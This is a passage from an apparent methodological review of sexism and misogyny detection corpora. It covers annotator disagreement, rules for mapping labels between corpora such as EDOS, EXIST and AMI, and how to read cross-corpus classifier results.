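Most projects treat disagreement as an error to remove. Leonardelli and colleagues argue that "reconciling" different readings makes little sense for subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language, and that corpora should keep every annotator's vote. A majority label hides the difference between a tweet that split its annotators two to one and a tweet on which all three agreed. It can also hide disagreement between groups of annotators. They describe a corpus of tweets about Brexit in which three Muslim immigrants and three other people labelled each tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups opposed each other completely, it was the immigrants who saw hate.

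Keeping the votes also helps explain a classifier's mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that errors were more common on comments that annotators had disagreed on, as Samory and colleagues had found for English tweets. Bazaid and Zubiaga also compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with AraBERT, a smaller Arabic model that they trained on the corpus. The macro-F1 scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.77, but GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while AraBERT missed implicit and benevolent sexism. Macro-F1 doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a moderator.

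Training on annotators' votes is less clearly useful. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on the proportion of annotators who labelled each comment sexist, macro-F1 barely changed. Predictions moved closer to the votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the models still could not reliably predict which comments annotators would disagree on.

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object to treating every annotator's view as valid, because this gives equal standing to all positions on sexism, including those of people who deny it. (Talat is credited as Waseem on the 2016 corpus.) They distinguish offence from sexism, which annotators often confuse. Offence is a personal reaction that only the person who feels it can report, whereas sexism depends on stereotypes that a society shares. These stereotypes exist even when a particular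 reader doesn't mind them, as when someone likes the idea that women need protecting.

They recommend labelling offence and sexism separately, and asking annotators whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group. They also recommend recruiting feminist scholars, activists and people with experience of sexism, and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge.

Jiang and colleagues' results support the objection. If people who resent women's demands for equality tend to find less sexism, their votes partly measure their own prejudice, and a majority vote or an average would pass that prejudice on to the classifier. The Brexit corpus also supports the objection, since the people the tweets targeted may have recognised something the others missed. Leonardelli and colleagues can cite the same corpus in support of their position, because nobody would have noticed the difference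 without the individual votes.

The proposed remedy is harder to defend. Asking about stereotypes would not settle the cases that EXIST and EDOS label differently, since a woman who complains about a stereotype also refers to it. A slur may not refer to any particular stereotype. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. AMI's six experts reached an agreement of only 0.45 on the type of misogyny, and Waseem and Hovy's reviewer, who studied gender, disputed many of their labels. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that belonging to the targeted group may not be enough, and that finding annotators who can recognise every instance is probably impossible.

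The two positions conflict more over how to use annotators' votes than over whether to publish them. Abercrombie also co-wrote the study by Jiang and colleagues, which keeps every vote together with the annotator's attitudes. Published votes don't have to be weighted equally. Kirk and colleagues chose strict guidelines and an expert's decision, but they still released each annotator's labels with an identifying number. Researchers can therefore go back to the votes if they distrust the experts, or leave out annotators they distrust. Neither is possible with Waseem and Hovy's corpus, because they released only the final labels, which don't show which tweets their reviewer disputed.

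## Matching the labels of one corpus to another

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English corpora. They gave Waseem and Hovy's "sexist" tweets and AMI's "misogynous" tweets the same label because they found no clear distinction between the two terms in earlier research. When they measured how similar the classes were, Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to toxic comments from Wikipedia than to AMI's misogynous tweets. Since labels with similar names can cover classes that have little in common, it is safer to match them by definition, as long as the researcher also tests the mapping on posts.

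### From two definitions to a rule

A mapping takes four steps:

1. Write both definitions side by side, with the annotation guidelines if they are public. Note what each definition includes, excludes and does not mention.
2. Mark each pair of labels as equal, narrower, broader, overlapping or without counterpart.
3. Turn the marks into a rule that covers every label in both corpora, including the negative ones.
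4. Apply the rule to borderline posts, and change it where the result contradicts either definition.

For step 1, researchers can use the five questions that Khurana and colleagues recommend for defining hate speech. Khurana and colleagues applied these questions to 20 English corpora and found that only five corpora make clear whether dominant groups, such as white people, can be targets. None of the 20 answers the question about the speaker.

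Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, turned the questions into a grid that marks each aspect of hate speech as included, excluded or unmentioned. In their reading, Waseem and Hovy's list includes slurs, stereotypes and insults to a group, excludes dominant groups, and does not mention incitement to discrimination. The grid is quick to use, but it loses detail. For example, Waseem and Hovy's list covers only *negative* stereotypes, which a tick for "stereotypes" does not show, so it is better to keep the original wording next to the ticks.

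For step 2, label A is narrower than label B, and B is broader than A, if every post that fits A also fits B but some posts fit only B. The labels overlap if some posts fit both, some fit only A, and some fit only B. The table below shows which of these relations holds for some pairs of labels, based on their definitions.

| Label | Compared with | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, "sexist" | Jha and Mamidi, "hostile" | broader by definition, equal in the data | "Hostile" requires an openly negative emotion, but Jha and Mamidi took over the whole class |
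| Jha and Mamidi, "benevolent" | EDOS, "backhanded gendered compliments" | broader | EDOS puts other friendly stereotypes under "immutable gender differences" |
| AMI, "misogynous" | EXIST, "sexist" | narrower | EXIST adds friendly prejudice, and reports and criticism of sexism |
| AMI, "misogynous" | EXIST, "misogyny and non-sexual violence" | overlapping | AMI adds objectification and sexual harassment; EXIST adds tweets that condemn violence |
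| AMI, "active" | EDOS | without counterpart | EDOS separates individuals from groups only within "prejudiced discussion" |
| EXIST, "reported" | EDOS | without counterpart | Reports are part of "not sexist" and have no label of their own |

When a label is marked "narrower" than a label in another corpus, a researcher can convert only the items that have it. For example, if every misogynous tweet is sexist, a researcher can rename AMI's "misogynous" class "sexist", but cannot rename the other class "not sexist", because it may contain sexist compliments.

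A researcher can estimate how much this matters by reading a random sample of the negative class. Suppose 5% of the negative posts are sexist. In AMI's EVALITA 2018 corpus of English tweets, where 44.9% are misogynous, the mapping would then mislabel about 6% of sexist tweets. In Guest and colleagues' Reddit corpus, where only about 10% of posts are misogynous, it would mislabel almost a third of sexist posts.

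The share of posts with a matching label is a better measure of a mapping than the number of matching labels. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) reuses a corpus of comments from the code-sharing website GitHub that was originally built to study discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. The paper justifies this choice partly by noting that 11 of the corpus's 13 categories correspond to forms of sexism or misogyny. However, the other two categories could contain most of the comments or hardly any.

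### Construction, scope and structure

Kirk and colleagues reviewed seven earlier taxonomies of sexism or misogyny before writing their own, and found that the seven differ in construction, scope and structure. Each difference causes a different problem for matching labels between corpora.

*Construction* means whether researchers derived the categories from theory or from posts. Jha and Mamidi took theirs from Glick and Fiske's theory. Parikh and colleagues built 23 categories from the perspective of the people targeted, including ones for discrimination related to menstruation and to motherhood. Guest and colleagues started from earlier research and revised their categories as they read new posts. Kirk and colleagues combined theory with posts.

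Labels from theory tend to describe an attitude, while those from personal accounts tend to describe a situation. If a boss tells a pregnant employee to stay at home for her own good, Jha and Mamidi would label the remark benevolent, and Parikh and colleagues would probably label it motherhood. Neither label implies the other, so no rule can convert one into the other.

*Scope* means what the top label covers, and the label's name is a poor guide to it. Kirk and colleagues classify Jha and Mamidi's taxonomy as one of misogyny, although the paper's title refers to sexism. They also point out that Zeinert and colleagues formally define misogyny as a kind of hate speech, but in practice use the term for something close to the broad "sexism" of EDOS.

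"Hate speech" also means different things in different corpora. Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, cite a corpus of 100,000 tweets in which the term covers only threats and incitement to violence, while insults fall under "offensive language". Three other corpora count all of these as hate speech. Different labels can also mean the same thing. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) argues that posts labelled "identity attack" fit within the concept of hate speech.

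*Structure* means how the labels relate to each other. A researcher can merge EDOS's eleven vectors into its four categories, or into the single label "sexist", but cannot recover the vectors from "sexist" without new annotators. Mapping EXIST's types to AMI's behaviours is harder, because an EXIST tweet can have several types and an AMI tweet has only one behaviour. If a tweet is marked both "objectification" and "sexual violence", the researcher must either choose which type takes precedence or leave the tweet out.

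Researchers should also check that comments with a lower label carry the upper one too. In a large corpus of Wikipedia comments, "toxic" is meant to include "obscene" and "insult", but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments and 301 insults that were not marked "toxic". A rule that used only the upper label would treat these comments as harmless.

The number of votes a label requires is also part of the structure. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) combines several corpora and, where individual votes are available, accepts a label chosen by at least two annotators, even if they are a minority. Under that rule, an EXIST tweet would need only two of six votes to be labelled sexist instead of four, so the positive class would grow even though the definition stayed the same.

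### Four borderline cases

The table below applies five label schemes to four kinds of post. "Open" means that the published definition does not settle the answer.

| Post | Waseem and Hovy | Jha and Mamidi | AMI | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" | probably "neither" | "benevolent" | open | "sexist" | "sexist" |
| A man is called a "bitch" | "sexist" | open | "not misogynous" | open | "sexist" |
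| A woman describes being harassed | open, probably "neither" | open, probably "others" | open, probably "not misogynous" | "sexist" | "not sexist" |
| "Men are trash" | probably "neither" | open | "not misogynous" | open | "not sexist" |

Eight of the 20 answers are open, but the annotators still had to label the posts that raised those questions. A researcher can therefore search the corpus for similar posts and check their labels. To find out how EXIST's annotators labeled slurs aimed at men, for instance, one could look at the tweets that contain both "bitch" and "he".

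Whether the "delicate flowers" sentence is misogynous under AMI depends on how annotators read "hate or prejudice against women", since it could count as a stereotype but expresses no hatred. HatEval's guidelines, which Fortuna and colleagues reproduce, define a misogynous text as one that expresses hating towards women, so the sentence would not count as misogynous there, even though HatEval reused many AMI tweets.

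Some schemes do not treat stereotypes as sexism. *Gender Bias in Text* (Doughman and Khreich, 2022) lists stereotyping and sexism as separate kinds of gender bias. It places "how smart you are, for a girl" under benevolent sexism and the claim that all girls like playing with dolls under stereotyping. Both would be sexist under EDOS and EXIST. The sentence about flowers contains a stereotype and a compliment, so it could go under either of Doughman and Khreich's headings.

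A sexist slur aimed at a man meets the first criterion on Waseem and Hovy's list, which covers any sexist or racial slur, whoever the target is. EDOS also counts it as sexist, under its vector for casual slurs, although its general definition requires abuse directed towards women. A researcher who compared only the general definitions would wrongly expect EDOS and AMI to agree on this case.

EDOS has 910 posts labelled as casual slurs, and the label does not record who was insulted. Under the AMI scheme, slurs aimed at women could count as "discredit", while those aimed at men would not count as misogynous. A researcher mapping EDOS to AMI therefore has to read all 910 posts or leave them out. Leaving them out reduces the sexist share of the corpus from 24.3% to 20.7%.

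**A report of sexism.** EXIST is the exception here because it puts reports of sexism in the positive class. ODESIA's *Sexism identification*, a page about the 2021 task, already includes criticism of sexism in that class, but the organisers' overview from that year does not, so it is unclear which wording the first annotators saw. The short description of the 2026 edition in *EXIST*, a page by CLEF, the conference that hosts the task, refers only to "sexist expressions or behaviours", so someone who read nothing else could easily miss the rule about reports.

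A researcher can match the 2023 EXIST tweets to EDOS by mapping the intention label "direct" to "sexist", and "reported" and "judgemental" to "not sexist". Of the 3,163 tweets with an agreed intention label, this moves 1,269 to the negative class. The mapping will mislabel some tweets, since a writer can condemn one sexist remark with another. It cannot be used on the 2021 corpus, which has no intention labels.

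Waseem and Hovy's list has no item for reports of sexism, but it does include using a slur, which a woman does when she quotes the insult she received. Jha and Mamidi searched for #everydaysexism, a hashtag for reporting sexism, so they probably found many reports, but they do not say how they treated them.

Other researchers have decided such cases in advance. *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022) describes guidelines that cover reported sexism, remarks aimed at men and comments with too little context. The researchers wrote them to reflect the daily work of the newspaper's moderators, not as a general definition. The guidelines may not suit another forum, but other researchers can look up how they treat each case.

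**Sexism against men.** Jha and Mamidi and the EXIST organisers use the dictionary definition of sexism as "typically" against women, which leaves open whether sexism against men counts. An EXIST annotator who labelled "Men are trash" sexist would struggle to choose a type, because all five types describe prejudice against women. In Waseem and Hovy's scheme, the answer depends on the word "minority", which Khurana and colleagues take to exclude men.

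EDOS excludes abuse of men, except for posts that use women's supposed traits to attack them. It labels these posts as gender stereotypes, so telling a man that he cries like a girl counts as sexist. The psychological scales behind Samory and colleagues' codebook also include statements about men, so a mapping that involves their corpus needs an explicit rule for posts about men.

### Where racist posts go

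Waseem and Hovy's corpus has a separate class for racist posts, Jha and Mamidi's contains no racist posts, and EDOS includes them in "not sexist". In EDOS, posts that annotators flagged as abuse of another group make up 14% of the "not sexist" class.

A researcher can reduce Waseem and Hovy's three labels to two by dropping the racist tweets, counting them as negatives, or merging them with the sexist ones into "hate". To show the effect, suppose a classifier flags 80% of the sexist tweets, 50% of the racist ones and 10% of the rest. These rates are invented, and the classifier's output is the same in every row.

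| Racist tweets | Positive class | Tweets | Class share | F1 of the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dropped | 3,383 sexist | 14,942 | 22.6% | 0.75 |
| counted as negatives | 3,383 sexist | 16,914 | 20.0% | 0.66 |
| merged into "hate" | 5,355 sexist or racist | 16,914 | 31.7% | 0.72 |

Dropping the racist tweets gives the best score because it removes the hardest negatives. The classifier only has to separate sexist tweets from harmless ones, and it could do so by flagging anything hostile. Jha and Mamidi's corpus has this weakness.

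If the racist tweets count as negatives, the classifier has to recognise sexism in particular. This choice is the closest match to EDOS, and the proportions are similar, since racist tweets would make up 15% of Waseem and Hovy's negative class. But nearly all of those tweets come from one account that attacks Islam, so they are much less varied than the flagged posts in EDOS. Some may also attack Muslim women, which would make them sexist under the EDOS definition, so a researcher should search the racist class for words about women before labelling all of it "not sexist".

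Merging the sexism and racism classes changes the task from detecting sexism to detecting hate. More than a third of the positive tweets would then be racist, and a classifier could improve its score by getting better at detecting racism alone. The official HatEval results have the same limitation because they combine hate speech against women with hate speech against immigrants.

Counting racist posts as negatives is usually the best choice when comparing sexism detectors, since a moderator's classifier will also be run on racist posts. Dropping them makes sense mainly when the other corpus has none.

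MMHS150K is a corpus of 150,000 tweets with images, collected with 51 terms associated with hate speech, and sexism is one of its several hate classes. *A Context-aware Attention and Graph Neural Network-based Multimodal Framework for Misogyny Detection* (Rehman, Zahoor et al., 2025) kept the 3,494 tweets labelled as sexism, dropped the other kinds of hate, and added 10,000 tweets that were not hateful. It used 80% of the result for training and 20% for testing. Its classifier, which combines text and image, reached a macro-F1 of 0.866.

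Rehman and colleagues call their two classes "sexism" and "non-sexism". A racist tweet without any sexism would belong to "non-sexism", but they left out all such tweets. Their score of 0.866 therefore measures how well the classifier separates sexist tweets from harmless ones, and it would probably fall if they put the other hateful tweets back. Their selection also raised the share of sexist tweets from 2.3% in the full corpus to 26% in their version.

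In the same paper, Rehman and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.880 on MAMI's misogynous memes. The two scores are nearly equal, but they do not show that sexism and misogyny are equally easy to detect, because half of MAMI's test memes are misogynous and its negative class was not limited in the same way. The MAMI score is also doubtful, because macro-F1 cannot be higher than accuracy when a test set has two classes of equal size, and the paper reports an accuracy of only 0.874.

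### Reducing every corpus to two labels

Corpora are easiest to combine using a yes-or-no label, because almost every scheme has one or can produce one. Kirk and colleagues combined corpora this way to find posts for EDOS. They took English posts about women from seven earlier corpora, including EXIST 2021, both AMI corpora of 2018, and the corpora of Samory and of Guest. They acknowledged that the definitions were inconsistent and used each corpus's top-level label, which was "sexist" in some and "misogynous" in others. A BERT model trained on 90% of the posts reached a macro-F1 of 80% on the remaining 10%.

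This was good enough for their purpose, which was to choose posts for labelling. From each platform, they took 1,000 posts spread evenly across the model's scores, from least to most likely to be sexist, and another 1,000 on which the model disagreed strongly with Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. People then labelled all of these posts under the EDOS definitions, so the model's mistakes could affect which posts entered the corpus but not their labels.

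The 80% is much weaker evidence that a classifier can detect sexism in general. Kirk and colleagues drew the test posts from the same seven corpora as the training posts, in the same proportions, so the model could learn how each corpus was labelled. For example, it might recognise the style of an EXIST tweet and flag a report of harassment that it would not flag in another corpus. The figure also doesn't show how the model did on each corpus, and a low score on a small one would barely affect it.

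Two other details make the figure hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each corpus, but not across corpora. The two AMI corpora share hundreds of tweets, so some may be in both the training and the test set. Another of the seven corpora, from the OffensEval shared task on offensive language, has labels for whether a tweet is offensive and whom it targets, but none for sexism. Kirk and colleagues do not explain how they converted these labels, and may have treated any offensive tweet about women as sexist.

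Merging labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) maps sixteen corpora in four languages to "Hate" and "Neutral", merging "offensive" with "hate" in three of them and implicit with explicit abuse in a fourth. The paper warns that this may inflate apparent recall where the original positive class was broader. Crude insults then count as hate, so finding them raises a classifier's recall even if it misses the posts that most definitions of hate speech cover. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) merges finer labels in the same way before testing classifiers across corpora.

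Merging labels loses less detail if the researcher keeps the original labels for the test posts. The researcher can then train a classifier on a merged "sexist" label and still calculate its recall separately for threats, slurs and compliments in EDOS. Low recall for compliments would show that the training posts contained few of them or that the annotators of those posts had labelled them "not sexist".

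Corpora can also be combined without reducing them to two labels. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* has both a yes-or-no version of its combined data and a version with one class per target group. The second version separates hatred of women from racism, but still treats everything said against women as one kind of hate.

*CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a paper from the EDOS shared task, left the labels as they were because the same label may be defined differently in another corpus, or annotators may have applied it differently. The model was given the name of each label with a short code for the corpus, so it could learn that "hate speech" has different meanings in different corpora. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which corpus's meaning to use for new posts.

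Moghaddam and colleagues propose translating every corpus into a common scheme. For five corpora, this takes five mappings instead of the ten needed to compare them in pairs. They built a taxonomy with 17 dimensions, such as target, intensity and directness, from the labels of 18 corpora. But they left out corpora about one specific kind of abuse, and none of the five schemes in the table of borderline cases was among their sources. Their definition of abuse also requires hurtful language, so it is unclear where a sexist compliment would go.

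### Measuring how similar two labels are

Fortuna and colleagues tested their mapping by comparing the words in each class. They represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers, with similar vectors for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the word vectors in each message, then averaged the message vectors in each class, and measured the distances between the class averages.

Waseem and Hovy's "sexist" tweets were closest to the same corpus's combined class of racist and sexist tweets, followed by the toxic Wikipedia comments and then AMI's "misogynous" tweets. AMI's misogynous tweets were closer to the "offensive" tweets of another corpus than to Waseem and Hovy's sexist ones. Fortuna and colleagues call the result for the sexist tweets unexpected and leave the explanation to further work.

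The distances reflect vocabulary and topic as well as meaning. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets are largely about a cooking show and women in football, whereas the AMI organisers searched for slurs, so the two classes could be far apart even if both groups of annotators used the same definition. The average of a large and varied class, such as toxic comments, may also lie near the middle of all the texts and so be fairly close to every other class. The result is a good reason to check the mapping, but it does not prove that "sexist" and "misogynous" have different meanings.

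A similar problem affects their measure of how uniform each class is. Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most uniform class, and almost all of them come from one account. A single author's style is a more likely explanation than the one Fortuna and colleagues suggest, which is that such specific classes are uniform because they are well defined.

They also ran Perspective on each class. Its F1 for "hate speech" varied considerably from corpus to corpus, and it recognised sexism and misogyny better than racism. Each test included only the class being tested and the harmless messages, so Perspective did not have to tell one kind of abuse from another. Rehman and colleagues' result on MMHS150K has the same limitation.

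A later study, *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data* (2024), compares eight corpora in English and German and measures the similarity of their definitions separately from that of their posts. Participants read basic details about the corpora and rated the similarity of the definitions from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the average rating n to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (n − 1) / 9. They measured the similarity of the posts from word vectors. With both figures, a researcher can tell whether two corpora differ because of their definitions or because of their topics. However, the ratings cover only the written definitions, which annotators may have applied differently.

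In *DefVerify*, Khurana and colleagues tested whether classifiers follow the definition used in their training corpus. They started with HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short test sentences, and recorded which group each sentence attacks and how it refers to that group. They added sentences attacking men and white people, and others that are offensive but not hateful. Then they trained two kinds of language model on each of six corpora. Because the test sentences are simple, Khurana and colleagues expected the models to reach at least 80% accuracy on every aspect that a corpus's definition includes.

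The models did much worse on these sentences than on the test sets of their own corpora. One corpus defines hate speech to include inciting violence, expressing hatred and insulting a group, but models trained on it did well only on violence. Another explicitly includes dominant groups as targets, but models trained on it missed much of the hate against those groups. Two corpora with the same definition could therefore produce classifiers that behave differently.

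To apply this test to Waseem and Hovy's labels, Khurana and colleagues mapped attacks on women or trans people to sexism, and attacks on Black people, Muslims or immigrants to racism. Waseem and Hovy's criteria do not mention trans people, so a classifier trained on their corpus might fail on sentences attacking trans people even if it had learned the corpus's definition correctly.

The most direct way to compare two labels is to have annotators relabel a sample of posts from one corpus under the other's scheme, as Samory and colleagues did with Jha and Mamidi's tweets. This gives a percentage for each label instead of a mark such as "broader", and it is the only one of these methods that shows how many posts in the negative class would move to the positive class.

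## Testing one classifier on several corpora

A cross-corpus test requires only a classifier and the published corpora, so it takes less work than relabelling posts under a second scheme, which requires new annotators. Both methods can help show whether two labels mean the same thing, but the results of a cross-corpus test are easier to misread. Pamungkas and colleagues concluded from such a test that misogyny is different from sexism. They may be right, but other explanations fit their scores at least as well.

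### How to read the grid

The researcher picks one type of classifier and several corpora, and maps the labels to a common pair such as "sexist" and "not sexist". The researcher then trains a separate copy of the classifier on each corpus and runs every copy on every test set. Five corpora give 25 scores, which go into a grid with a row for each training corpus and a column for each test corpus. The diagonal holds the within-corpus scores, for which the training and test posts come from the same corpus.

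Comparing scores down a column is safest. All copies of the classifier in a column are tested on the same posts, with the same labels and class share, so any difference between their scores comes from their training. The test set changes along a row, so a score may fall only because the new test set is harder.

Each column also needs the score of a program that flags every post. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of posts in the positive class, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On the English test set of AMI EVALITA 2018, where 46% of the tweets are misogynous, this gives an F1 of 0.63, which a reader could mistake for a decent cross-corpus result.

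Precision and recall reveal more than F1 about how the definitions in two corpora differ. If "sexist" in one corpus covers everything labeled "misogynous" in another, plus compliments, a classifier trained on the sexism corpus should find most of the misogynous posts, with some false alarms. A classifier trained on the misogyny corpus should make few false alarms on the sexism corpus but miss the compliments. Low recall in both directions doesn't fit this pattern, and often means that the vocabulary differs between the two corpora.

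### Causes of a drop and their controls

A classifier can do badly on a new corpus for many reasons, and a single score does not show which ones are responsible, so each possible cause needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Have the same annotators label one set of posts under both schemes, then train on one set of labels and test on the other |
| Topics and search terms | Split one corpus by topic, or remove the search terms, and measure the drop while the definition stays the same |
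| Platform | Use a corpus that covers two platforms, such as EDOS, and train on the Reddit posts and test on the Gab posts |
| Class share | Resample the posts so that every corpus has the same share, or compare recall and false positive rates instead of F1 |
| Annotators | Have a second group label the same posts under the same guidelines, then train on one group's labels and test on the other's |
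| Size of the training set | Cut every training set to the same number of posts |
| Chance | Train each copy several times from different random starting points |

The platform control is imperfect because people on Reddit's manosphere forums and on Gab also discuss different topics. The controls for definitions and annotators are the most expensive because they require new annotators, which a cross-corpus test was supposed to avoid.

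### Misogyny and sexism in five English corpora

Pamungkas and colleagues used the two English AMI corpora of 2018, the sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's corpus, HatEval's tweets about women, and the OffensEval corpus of 14,100 tweets labelled offensive or not. Their classifiers were a support vector machine, a recurrent neural network and BERT. They removed the duplicates they found between training and test sets. Their scores imply that about 22% of the test tweets from Waseem and Hovy's corpus are sexist, so they apparently left out the racist tweets.

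The grid below gives BERT's F1 for the positive class. The last row is calculated from the class shares.

| Trained on | AMI IberEval | AMI EVALITA | Waseem and Hovy | HatEval, women | OffensEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI IberEval | **0.84** | – | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| AMI EVALITA | – | **0.68** | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.33 | 0.62 | **0.76** | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| HatEval, women | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.44 | **0.66** | 0.14 |
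| OffensEval | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Nothing (flags every tweet) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Pamungkas and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on AMI lose much more performance when tested on Waseem and Hovy's tweets than on HatEval's. They infer that misogyny is closer to hate speech against women than to sexism, and cite Kate Manne's distinction between sexism and misogyny in support.

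The row for Waseem and Hovy's corpus is a problem for this argument. BERT trained on their sexist tweets scored 0.33 on the IberEval AMI corpus and 0.62 on the EVALITA one. Both corpora define "misogynous" the same way, so the definition cannot explain the difference. The classifier found 20% of the misogynous tweets at IberEval and 66% at EVALITA, but it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other tweets at IberEval and 39% at EVALITA. Its accuracy was slightly higher at IberEval (0.68 against 0.63). The EVALITA test set contains more stereotypes and claims of male superiority, so its tweets probably look more like Waseem and Hovy's, whether they are misogynous or not.

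The HatEval column has two problems. First, most of HatEval's tweets about women come from the AMI corpora, so even without exact duplicates, a classifier trained on AMI is tested on material similar to its training data. Second, accuracy had little room to drop, because BERT trained on HatEval itself reaches only 0.59 on these tweets, and never flagging anything would give 0.58. BERT trained on AMI EVALITA scores 0.06 higher than flagging every tweet would on HatEval, and 0.07 higher on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. By this measure, sexism is at least as close to misogyny as hate speech against women is.

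Low recall in both directions also suggests that differences in vocabulary contribute to the gap. BERT trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets found 20% of the misogynous tweets at IberEval, with a precision of 0.86. BERT trained on IberEval found 23% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, with a precision of 0.72. Each model seems to have recognised only the tweets that resembled its training data. This would be expected, because Waseem and Hovy's search terms included a cooking show and "feminazi", while IberEval's included slurs. Giving the support vector machine a lexicon of hurtful words raised its F1 on IberEval from 0.33 to 0.42, so part of the gap can be closed without changing any definitions.

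The two cells for training on one AMI corpus and testing on the other are empty. They would be the most useful control, because they would show how far a score falls when the definition stays the same. The closest substitute is a test across languages. A multilingual BERT trained on the Spanish IberEval tweets had an F1 of 0.54 on the English ones, compared with 0.84 for the English model. The languages differ, but the organisers used the same label scheme for both, so a score can fall this much without a difference in definition.

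In a second experiment, Pamungkas and colleagues added a second corpus to the training set. They report that hate speech against women was more useful than sexist tweets for detecting misogyny. This was true of the support vector machine and, less clearly, of the recurrent network, but BERT, which they consider their best model for such transfers, gave the opposite result. On IberEval, BERT's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.83 when they added Waseem and Hovy's tweets, but to 0.76 when they added HatEval's instead. Small differences mean little, because the paper gives two BERT scores for the same setting on three of the corpora, and each pair differs by two or three points.

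Pamungkas and colleagues acknowledge that collection methods and annotation "heavily" influence cross-corpus scores. This undermines their conclusion, because they held neither constant. Testing whether misogyny differs from sexism would require the same people to label one collection of tweets twice, once for each concept.

### The opposite conclusion from the same corpora

Frenda, Ghanem and colleagues (2019), in *Online Hate Speech against Women*, compared misogyny and sexism in tweets and found the two similar. They used the training sets of both English AMI corpora, along with 2,503 sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's corpus and an equal number labelled "neither". They gave a support vector machine the same kinds of features for each dataset: character and word sequences, and lists of terms about topics such as sexuality, women and the body. Its accuracy was 0.76 on AMI IberEval, 0.79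 on AMI EVALITA and 0.89 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

Frenda and colleagues trained and tested a new classifier within each corpus, using ten rounds of cross-validation. They did not test across corpora, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained on misogyny can detect sexism. The scores show that the method suits all three corpora, but not that the corpora are similar, since the same method might suit spam and film reviews equally well.

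Their word counts are better evidence, but the results are mixed. The misogynous and the sexist tweets both mention women more than the harmless tweets do, and terms about sexuality and the body help to identify both. But the misogynous tweets average about two swear words each, compared with about 0.5 in the sexist ones. Frequent sequences in the sexist tweets include "I'm not sexist" and "but women are". A classifier that counted single words reached an accuracy of 0.88 on these tweets, probably because such stock phrases make them easy to identify.

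The two studies therefore reach opposite conclusions from largely the same tweets. Neither design separates differences in the meaning of "sexist" and "misogynous" from differences in how the researchers found the posts.

### General toxicity against sexist tweets

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) examined how well a general abuse detector, of the kind many platforms use, works on narrower kinds of abuse. They trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had labelled a tenth of these "toxic", meaning rude, hateful or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the conversation. The researchers then tested the model on tweets from Waseem and Hovy's corpus and from a larger one by Founta and colleagues.

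| Test tweets | Source | Number | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Founta and colleagues | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | Founta and colleagues | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | Waseem and Hovy | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | Waseem and Hovy | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal | Founta and colleagues | 53,851 | 96% |

The macro-F1 for the whole test set was 0.90 despite the failure on sexism, because sexist tweets make up less than 4% of the set. Missing every one of them would have lowered the classifier's overall accuracy by only one more point.

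Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then tested several explanations one at a time, which makes their study a good model for others. They first varied the ratio of harmless to toxic comments in the training set. With a higher ratio, the classifier found fewer offensive tweets and raised fewer false alarms, while macro-F1 stayed at 0.90. Next they kept the ratio fixed and tripled the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, which did not change the results.

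To test the effect of topics, the researchers used a program that groups texts by the words that occur together. Of the 20 topics it found, 11 were about Wikipedia itself, including editing, deleting pages and citing sources, and these covered 54% of the comments. Removing the harmless comments on these topics raised the share of sexist tweets detected from 26% to 30%, and the share of normal tweets correctly classified from 96% to 97%. Changing the proportion of each class had always improved one of these figures and worsened the other, so the researchers attribute the improvement in both to topics.

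Even after improving by four points, the classifier misses 70% of the sexist tweets. The definition of toxicity is a likely reason, because a calm remark that women can't drive is not especially rude. The classifier did find every sexist tweet in the topic made up of swear words. Waseem and Hovy's labels are probably another reason. Samory and colleagues' workers judged only 41% of a sample of the tweets labelled sexist to be sexist, so some of the tweets the classifier missed may not be sexist.

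### Training on two sexism corpora

In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) combined EDOS with the corpus of Samory and colleagues, trained BERT on 70% of the combined posts, and tested it on the rest and on three other sources. Samory and colleagues had earlier found that classifiers relied on a narrow set of linguistic markers and transferred poorly.

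| Test posts | Sexist | Not sexist | Share sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined corpus | 1,987 | 8,103 | 20% |
| EXIST | 1,636 | 1,800 | 48% |
| Guest and colleagues' Reddit corpus | 611 | 5,777 | 10% |
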